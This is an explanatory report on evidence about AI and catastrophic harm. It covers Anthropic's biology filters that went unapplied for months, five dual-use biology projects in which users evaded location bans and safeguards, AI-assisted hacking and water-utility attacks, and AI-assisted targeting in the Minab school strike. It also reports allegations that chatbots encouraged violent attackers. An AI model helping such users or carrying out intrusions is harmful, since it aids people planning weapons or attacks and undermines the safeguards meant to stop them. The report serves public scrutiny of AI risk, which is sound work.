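The Next Web reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with biological filters, to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but many of the firms' checks were too weak to stop even the kind of attacker that CB-1 describes.

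Anthropic used a model to search for harmful biology in everything people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger. The evidence supports this, although an automated search can miss things and staff read only a small fraction of the transcripts.

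It matters more that the gap lasted so long without anyone at the company noticing. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It now thinks the risk in February was low, though the rating it published at the time was very low. Any estimate of what share of harm safeguards prevent therefore has to allow for the chance that they are switched off somewhere, which testing the filters themselves would not reveal. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed arguments also applies here.

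Doubts about safeguards also raise the question of why a company should not withhold the model as a precaution. Anthropic argues in its February report that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and continued development keeps it in a position to do beneficial things. The benefits it lists include making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. These benefits may be real, but Anthropic is weighing them itself, and it would lose the most from stopping.

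Anthropic also considers how much risk its models add to that already posed by other companies' systems, and how much risk there would be if every developer behaved as it does. The first comparison is needed because withholding one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The second is needed because if every company reasoned this way, none would withhold its models.

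### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own thresholds, choose most of the tests and decide whether their models have passed. No outsider can overrule a judgement such as "below CB-2". Because there are so few experts and their ratings vary so much, a company that wanted a particular answer could probably find grounds for it.

Sceptics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their models, because a warning that a product might help to build a weapon also advertises how capable the product is. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published a report in September 2026 on misuse of its models, including attempts at biological research. But a company about to sell shares also has reasons to look safe. The report came out two days after one of Anthropic's researchers announced his resignation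 over the way AI companies were behaving, so it can also be read as damage control.

The companies' decisions are better evidence than guesses about their motives. Neither company has announced that its models reached the higher biological thresholds, though it would have good reason to if it mainly wanted to look powerful. Both have also imposed restrictions that annoy paying customers. Some critics worry more about the incentive to avoid a higher rating. The AI news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement create a structural bias towards judging a threshold "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels.

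That criticism is correct that Anthropic treats uncertainty differently at its two thresholds. When the company is uncertain whether a model has reached CB-1, it assumes that the model has, but it concludes that a model has not reached CB-2 even while admitting uncertainty. This moves the burden of proof from those who think the model is safe to those who think it is dangerous. Anthropic partly makes up for this by adding safeguards that the threshold does not require.

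Testing by outsiders is the best answer to the criticism that AI companies judge their own models, and it has changed what companies do. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. In its first findings, four days later, it reported that an early version rarely refused requests in one test of dangerous biology when its outer filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup safeguard. Without SecureBio, OpenAI might have released the model with that flaw.

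Governments can also influence a release. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the models to the US government and agreed to its request to start with a small group of trusted partners.

Anthropic's biological judgements receive less outside scrutiny. Outside specialists helped design and run the tests of Mythos 5.1, but the system card reports an independent assessment only for other risks, such as automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February Risk Report's chapter on that subject, drawing on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a whole report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

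Publication is a weaker check, because companies choose what to reveal and readers usually learn of a failure only afterward. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known in February that the filters were off for 50,000 people. But the company later disclosed this and lowered its earlier assessment, which it would be unlikely to do in a purely promotional document. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic is more careless than other companies or just more open about its failures.

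The objection that companies move their thresholds has the most evidence behind it. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, and GovAI found that some of what the company had promised to do by itself had become recommendations for the entire industry. Three months later, Anthropic changed the threshold for new weapons. All three changes made the rules easier to meet, though each has a reasonable explanation and a policy written in 2023 could not have anticipated everything.

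Mowshowitz writes that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it has not. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he would still like them to honour thresholds that seem wrong in a particular case, because a commitment made in advance is meant to hold when there is pressure to release. A company could allow for honest mistakes by applying any looser definition only to models it has not yet tested. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have adopted its new wording for CB-2, but if it had already begun testing Mythos 5 by late May, it would have had to judge that model by the old wording.

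## Five biology projects that Anthropic blocked

Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that its models would help someone make a biological weapon. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five projects, found between December 2025 and August 2026, in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before.

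The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. All five projects were dual-use, meaning the same results could help develop either a medicine or vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It picked its most notable cases, so the five are not a representative sample of how biologists use Claude.

| Case | User and institution | Safeguards at the time | Later response |
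|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apparently civilian scientists, seeking a grant for work at a military research institute | Blocked the request | Banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies |
| 2 | A researcher outside the United States in a credible institutional setting | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Banned the user |
| 3 | A scientist seeking a grant for a state-associated disease laboratory | Did not intervene | Banned the account |
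| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme, looking for new medicines | Mostly did not intervene | Banned the account for breaking the rules on location |
| 5 | A researcher in a national research programme, with largely medical aims | Mostly did not intervene | Banned the account for breaking the rules on location |

"Blocked", the word used in newspaper headlines, describes only the first case well. In the third, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and experimental design. The fourth and fifth projects went largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic explains that it built its filters to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas these users were professionals working on something new.

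A ban seems more likely to delay a determined institution than to stop it. Even in the first case, the people running the banned accounts were back within days, the research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

### Why Anthropic could not tell what the research was for

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that nobody announces a wish to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way". Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, and acted because missing a real threat could have such serious consequences. Klein was concerned that a military institution was doing such work, but said Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon.

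Scientists working on a biological weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors had not told them the programme's overall goal. The harmful intent may therefore be the institution's rather than the scientist's, and an AI company could read every message from the scientist without finding any sign of it.

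Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, advised against inferring a weapons programme from the five cases (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). He said that all the diseases involved occur in parts of the world and threaten public health there, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A link to a military institute does not prove there is a weapons programme either, since the American military also funds research on infectious diseases that could endanger its troops.

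He would want to know about the researcher's other publications and interests, the institution's work and affiliations, and who funds the research. He would also look for separate evidence that the country has an active biological weapons programme. Outsiders cannot make any of these checks while the names are secret, but governments can in at least the first case, because Anthropic shared its findings with them.

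Although the users' efforts to hide who and where they were look more incriminating, they do little to distinguish a weapons scientist from someone working on a vaccine, because everyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it has to break the rules. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thought that the scientists might simply have wanted the best tools for their research and careers. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder much the same.

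The fifth researcher asked Claude to keep certain descriptions vague in official progress reports, which is more suspicious than what the others did. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one such project in 100 belongs to a weapons programme, and that half of the weapons scientists but only one in 20 of the others would make this request. The request would then raise the probability of a weapons programme from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. That would justify an investigation, but the innocent explanation would still be about ten times as likely.

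Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, and said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned weapons. If he is right about those countries, that is the kind of separate evidence Koblentz asks for, and it would raise the starting probability of 1 per cent, perhaps by a lot. But it would not show that these five projects belong to a state weapons programme, and Anthropic, which saw the conversations, did not go as far as Weber.

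The dispute about intent also leaves out accidents. Anthropic warns that the second project could have led to a serious laboratory accident. An outbreak that began this way could kill as many people as a deliberate attack.

### Interest, access and the missing comparison

The cases are good evidence that scientists at state-linked institutions wanted American AI models enough to break the rules to use them. The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The cases are also good evidence that such scientists could get access, since all of them either got some help from Claude or, in the first case, came back for it after a ban.

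We can learn much less from them about whether AI made a weapon more likely. The users already had scientific training and laboratories, and Anthropic saw signs that the second researcher's group probably had the biological material it needed. A lack of basic skill is therefore unlikely to be what keeps such institutions from making a weapon. They may not want one, in which case a better assistant changes nothing. If they do want one, an assistant that saves experts time could matter even though it teaches them little.

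Anthropic estimated that its weaker models gave the second researcher only limited uplift, mostly routine help with data analysis and study planning. Claude's hour of work on the third scientist's grant application looks more impressive, though nobody knows how good an application the scientist would have written alone, and a grant application is only a proposal. The size of the uplift in these cases is unknown because records of use have no control group and no published hands-on trial compares trained biologists working with and without AI.

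*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI lowers barriers for less skilled people and states. None of the five users was a novice, so their cases do not support the worry about untrained individuals. They fit better with the complaint that the field pays too little attention to governments.

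Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder points out that the company did not say how many had that potential. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, wrote for CNN that the company had identified about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity", which makes the ordinary projects sound suspicious too. The article also quotes Anthropic's statement that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but that statement comes from the report's chapter on hacking and was not about biology.

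A count like this can't measure misuse of AI as a whole. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators look for concerning activity on Claude using detection tools, tips from partners and public sources. They can't watch someone running an open model on a private computer, and they see little of what happens on a rival's service. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say whether another company's model had answered the requests that Claude refused in the first case. If Anthropic reports ten cases next year, the increase could mean that misuse has doubled or that the company looked harder.

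Some readers distrusted the report altogether. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Most details in the five cases cannot be verified. But Anthropic also wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude, and that most of what it found in its 30-day search was ordinary science, which a company trying to spread panic would be unlikely to say.

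Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins credited Anthropic with catching the users and publishing the cases, but was troubled that both were voluntary. No American policy requires companies to assess their models for such dangers. A less careful company could have had the same users without knowing it.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

In several smaller attacks, the intent was clear and the weapons were conventional. On January 1, 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan it (Fortune, 2025). He shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel.

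The chatbot probably made little difference. OpenAI told ABC News (2025) that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activity. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning* also describes the information as general and available elsewhere.

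Lawyers call something a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Asking whether AI was a but-for cause is the same as asking about the baseline. Police rarely need to answer this question, because a suspect is just as guilty either way. CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that, according to federal authorities, two men suspected of a California fertility clinic bombing that killed one person and injured four had used an AI program in their planning. This doesn't establish whether they would have managed without the program.

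ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the Las Vegas explosion among "mass casualty events" that chatbots have helped bring about. It also describes a stabbing at a Finnish school in May 2025, in which a 16-year-old wounded three classmates after months of using a chatbot to work on a plan and a manifesto. Both were serious crimes, but "mass casualty event" is a misleading term for an explosion that killed nobody. The Finnish case suggests that a disturbed young person can stay committed to violence for months. That is some evidence against Amodei's hope that such people lack patience, although a stabbing takes far less patience than a biological weapon would.

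Two shootings raise the possibility that a chatbot could affect a person's intent to commit violence. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The state's attorney general later opened an investigation into OpenAI, partly because of evidence that the suspect had used ChatGPT extensively, according to Mother Jones (2026). In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people and injured about 25, according to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account about eight months before the attack without telling police. The Guardian (2026) reported that victims' lawyers filed 30 lawsuits in September alleging that ChatGPT had induced the attack.

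No court has accepted that allegation, and many people who commit such crimes have never used a chatbot. But a threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that more people may be vulnerable to this influence than the field had expected. If chatbots strengthen some people's wish to kill, uplift studies will not measure this effect, even though the greatest danger in Righetti's model comes when willingness and ability rise together.

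The scientists in the biology cases had ability, but nobody could establish that they meant harm, while the people behind the smaller attacks meant harm but had little ability to cause it on a large scale. This fits Amodei's view that ability and intent to harm seldom go together, but the pattern may be partly an illusion. As Anthropic observes, skilled people can hide their intentions, so those who reveal them are mostly unskilled.

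### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

No known mass-casualty attack has depended on AI. This is stronger evidence against some claims of catastrophic risk than others. A single year without an AI-enabled epidemic would be almost enough to reject the claim that AI now enables about ten a year. The most extreme claim, that anyone can now carry out such an attack and many people want to, is already hard to believe.

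Careful warnings are about a much rarer event. Suppose that AI has been good enough to help an attacker for two years, and that the chance of a catastrophe was 10 per cent in each year. The probability of two years without a catastrophe would still be 81 per cent. The yearly chance would have to exceed about 78 per cent for that probability to fall below 5 per cent.

The estimates in Righetti's model for GovAI are lower still, at 0.15 per cent a year without help from AI and 1.05 per cent with it. The probability of two years without an epidemic is 99.7 per cent under the first figure and 97.9 per cent under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 50.5 per cent. It would take about 325 years without an epidemic to become 95 per cent sure of the lower figure, and AI will change in that time.

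Years without an attack could mean that AI gives attackers little help, that few people want to attack, or that filters and the police have stopped those who tried. If filters prevented attacks, those years are a poor guide to what would happen with an equally capable open model. The record is least informative about governments, because a state can develop a biological weapon in secret and never use it.

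## Cyberattacks: from breaking into computers to killing people

Hackers attack thousands of organisations every year, so claims about AI and hacking can be checked against much more evidence than claims about AI and biological weapons. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within a year, and perhaps within six months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet. In *The AI cyber threat is already here*, Wilson (2026) imagines that hundreds of organisations would then lose their computer systems, public transport would break down and industrial plants would explode. Much of this would do damage without killing people. An attack on computers would cause mass casualties only if it damaged or cut off something that keeps people alive.

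### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic first gave access to selected companies, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair their own software. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

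*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI (June 2026), distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs both skills. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and models already scored close to the maximum on some of the tests they relied on.

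It is unclear how much of the recent rise in reported flaws came from the model being better at finding them, because spending on the search also rose sharply. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The model did much worse on curl, a free program that experts had already checked with several AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Curl was an unusually hard test, though, because there may have been few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the large improvement in exploit writing was real, but that nobody could tell how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

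The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack by itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. Mythos Preview took it over in three of ten attempts. It never completed a second simulation, of an industrial site, because it got stuck in the office systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of the model had completed the company simulation six times in ten and the industrial one three times in ten.

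These tests made the attack easier than usual. AISI gave the model access to the networks at the start, nobody was defending them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Later models have improved on these abilities, but by less than Mythos Preview did. Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7 per cent of the runs on a benchmark of whole attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

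*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a test closer to physical harm. The security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems, in 2,520 attempts. Three models produced a complete plan about 90 per cent of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered leading models did so only 18 to 32 per cent of the time. An open model from outside the United States did so 36 per cent of the time, so attackers would still have some of this ability even if the best models were kept from the public. But Frenos, like RAND in its exercise on biological attacks, assessed only the plans and did not test what would happen if someone followed them.

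### Skill, staff and speed

The Anthropic report that describes the five biology projects also covers people who used its models to hack real organisations. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One criminal breach went from a first foothold to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to roughly 200 organisations.

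AI can ease more of the requirements in hacking than in biology. The novices in Active Site's laboratory had to carry out the model's advice themselves, but an AI agent can carry out an intrusion on its own, so it supplies practical skill as well as knowledge. It also does work that would otherwise need a team, so a lone attacker can avoid the trade-off between secrecy and competence that weakened Aum Shinrikyo. Finally, it speeds up attacks, which leaves defenders less time to respond.

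How much AI added is still uncertain. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier but, as with the biology projects, it had no comparison group. The attackers used Anthropic's weaker models and did not need its strongest, Mythos and Fable. None of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, and people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Attacks in which the AI acted more autonomously were not always more harmful, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

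These attackers wanted to steal, spy or extort money. One group claimed it could control equipment in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic presents this only as the group's claim.

### From an intrusion to mass deaths

Four things would generally have to happen before an intrusion killed people on a large scale. The attacker would have to gain control of a physical service, not only office computers. The staff would have to be unable to run the service by hand. The interruption would have to last longer than people could cope without the service, and affect many places at once, so that they could not help one another.

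An attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, did not get past the first of these. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) reports that hackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into the utility's computer systems and then tried to reach the systems that run its equipment. That attempt failed, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

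In July 2026, hackers affected physical services at many sites within days. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted more than 100 targeted water systems in at least 12 states (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall so many targets at once "with operational impact" (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Cybersecurity experts and federal officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States.

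In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the attack stopped a pump. Workers took manual control, restored the flow, and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The town's water tower usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), so the repair would have had to take about 30 times as long for the stored water to run out. Elsewhere, some people had to boil their water as a precaution, but the agency found that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

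The attacks were widespread but not a national failure, because they targeted a small fraction of the more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States. An outage at a single site can last for days without wider harm. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The country's wider electricity supply was unaffected.

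AI's contribution to these attacks is unclear. American officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a type of equipment involved in the water attacks. Specialists told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise needed but does not fundamentally change how hackers get in. Hackers linked to Iran had already broken into a Pennsylvania water facility in 2023, so such break-ins were possible without today's models.

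The four conditions are linked, because if many places fail together, each may wait longer for repair crews and outside help. The July attacks were large enough to test whether towns could recover separately, and most evidently could, but the attacks did not test recovery when a whole region needs help at once. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, wants the government to pay for manual controls, physical safety mechanisms and regular practice in using response plans. These measures would limit the harm from any attack, whether or not it involved AI.

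### Deaths linked to cyberattacks

The best evidence that cyberattacks kill people comes from hospitals, where even a short delay can matter. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in London. They used ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays. Hospitals and clinics cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack.

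The trust reviewed that patient's care in detail and found "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, according to BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The trust did not say that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time, so its finding is weaker than but-for causation. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

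In an earlier case, a family in Alabama sued a hospital over the death of a baby born there during a ransomware attack in 2019. NPR (2023) mentioned this lawsuit, among others, when it described most evidence of deaths from such attacks as anecdotal. The hospital denied responsibility and later settled, according to SecureWorld (2024), so no court decided whether the attack had contributed to the death.

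Statistics can reveal deaths that no investigation would identify. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients already admitted when an attack began. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

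About three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients die in hospital in normal times, so the increase is about one more death per 100 patients. ThreatDown quotes an earlier estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That estimate leaves out everyone not covered by Medicare, so the full toll was probably higher. This method can show that attacks raise the death rate without identifying which patients would otherwise have lived.

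These attacks predate ChatGPT, so they are a baseline for what criminals can do without it. If AI led to ten times as many similar attacks, the estimate would imply roughly 70 to 110 deaths a year among Medicare patients. That would be a serious harm, but a million deaths would be about 10,000 times as many. The comparison assumes that each attack is as deadly as before. Simultaneous attacks on every hospital in a region could be deadlier because patients would have nowhere else to go.

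Most of the attacks discussed so far require someone who intends to kill, but a hacker who wants only a ransom can also cause deaths. Qilin, the group that attacked Synnovis, said it was sorry for the harm but "not to blame". AI could therefore increase deaths from cyberattacks by helping more criminals make money.

### Whether defence and motive will hold

People who fear much larger attacks point out that hacking requires no laboratory or rare material, and that copying software costs almost nothing. One criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by reusing, with small changes, an approach that had worked once. In August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

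Copying helps less against physical services, because two companies may use the same software but have different equipment, backup supplies and staff. A widespread attack also alerts other possible victims. The July attacks quickly led to warnings across the water industry, although small utilities often lack the money and staff to act on them.

Defenders have the same AI tools, and often get them first. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. But finding flaws only helps if someone repairs them safely. Wilson reports that American officials blamed rushed software updates for outages in November 2026 that grounded all US air traffic and blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries. Repairs often take longer for industrial equipment because operators cannot simply switch it off.

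Most hackers also have little reason to kill. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company that tracks data theft for sale or ransom, counted about 1,500 such attacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 10,000, up 41 per cent from 2025, compared with average growth of 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. If AI had already transformed this kind of crime, one would expect a more sudden jump. Orange also found no attack in 2026 that AI had run automatically. This may be consistent with Anthropic's cases, in which people still chose the victims and handled the proceeds.

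Lee told Wilson that the danger was not as bad as people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise". The evidence supports this view. AI has already made it easier to break into computers, but nobody has shown that it can shut down an essential service across a large area for long enough to kill many people.

We can't rely on the motives of ordinary hackers to prevent deadly cyberattacks, mainly because governments may have different motives. American officials have warned for years about a group linked to China that keeps hidden access to essential services, which it could use in a conflict such as an invasion of Taiwan. Such a group already has the skill and staff to attack, but mostly lacks a reason to. A war could give it one, and it might then use AI to prepare attacks on many more sites at once.

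## AI target selection in the 2026 war on Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the American armed forces already had nearly everything required to kill people on a large scale, including orders, trained staff, aircraft and missiles. AI could still speed up finding, checking and approving targets, a process that limits how fast an air force can strike. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within about a month.

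On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the war's deadliest reported strike. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. The dispute about AI's role is over whether a system contributed to the deaths while people were using it for its normal purpose, not whether software acted against its users.

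### What Maven does and what people decide

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it can suggest targets, help staff set priorities and recommend weapons. Staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who credits AI with getting intelligence to aircraft crews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

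Accounts of Claude's role in Maven differ. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" and ranked them by importance. The difference may be mostly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said in a court case that it had used another language model, Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran. A claim that "AI" chose a target could therefore refer to any of several programs.

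People still approved the targets. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, think the military compound beside the school was a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up a list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers review it. Staff check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

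Human approval is a weak safeguard if people have no time to think. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that staff get an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check that a target is legitimate. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the campaign compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". Neither gives a figure in minutes. The average of 86 seconds between strikes doesn't measure review time, because many people can check targets at once and start days ahead. In a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers who each worked 24 hours over the two days before an attack could spend about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, or almost two and a half hours on each of 200.

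### How the school became a target

The school building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's compound. Satellite pictures showed that someone had since added walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings mentioned the school, but American data still listed the building as part of a naval base. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that officers are expected to check old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer images. It adds that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries rather than on Iran's navy, which President Trump made a top priority of the war.

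Staff may also have been warned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three people who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly displayed alerts to verify the old intelligence again, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If this is right, "over-reliance on AI" describes only part of the failure, because at that point people paid too little attention to their software.

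The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), the Trump administration first blamed Iran for the strike without providing evidence. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

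Public knowledge of the inquiry therefore comes mainly from officials who talked to reporters. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators blamed old intelligence, old satellite pictures and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Without the full document, outsiders can't tell how much weight the investigators gave to each cause. "Reliance" could mean that staff accepted a bad recommendation without checking it, or only that they used the software to work faster.

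### Whether AI caused the deaths

The companies involved have not accepted blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. His answer is believable, since armed forces have good reasons not to tell a supplier about secret operations. It also suggests a limit to the monitoring that uncovered the five biology projects, because he could not say whether Claude had helped to choose a school as a target.

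In March, Albergotti reported that his sources blamed the people who compiled the target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than human staff can, and a closer look at satellite pictures or an internet search would have revealed the school. Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Both accounts can be true if Maven took the site from records that people had failed to update. The software would then have repeated an old human error, and staff might have trusted the result more because it looked like a new recommendation.

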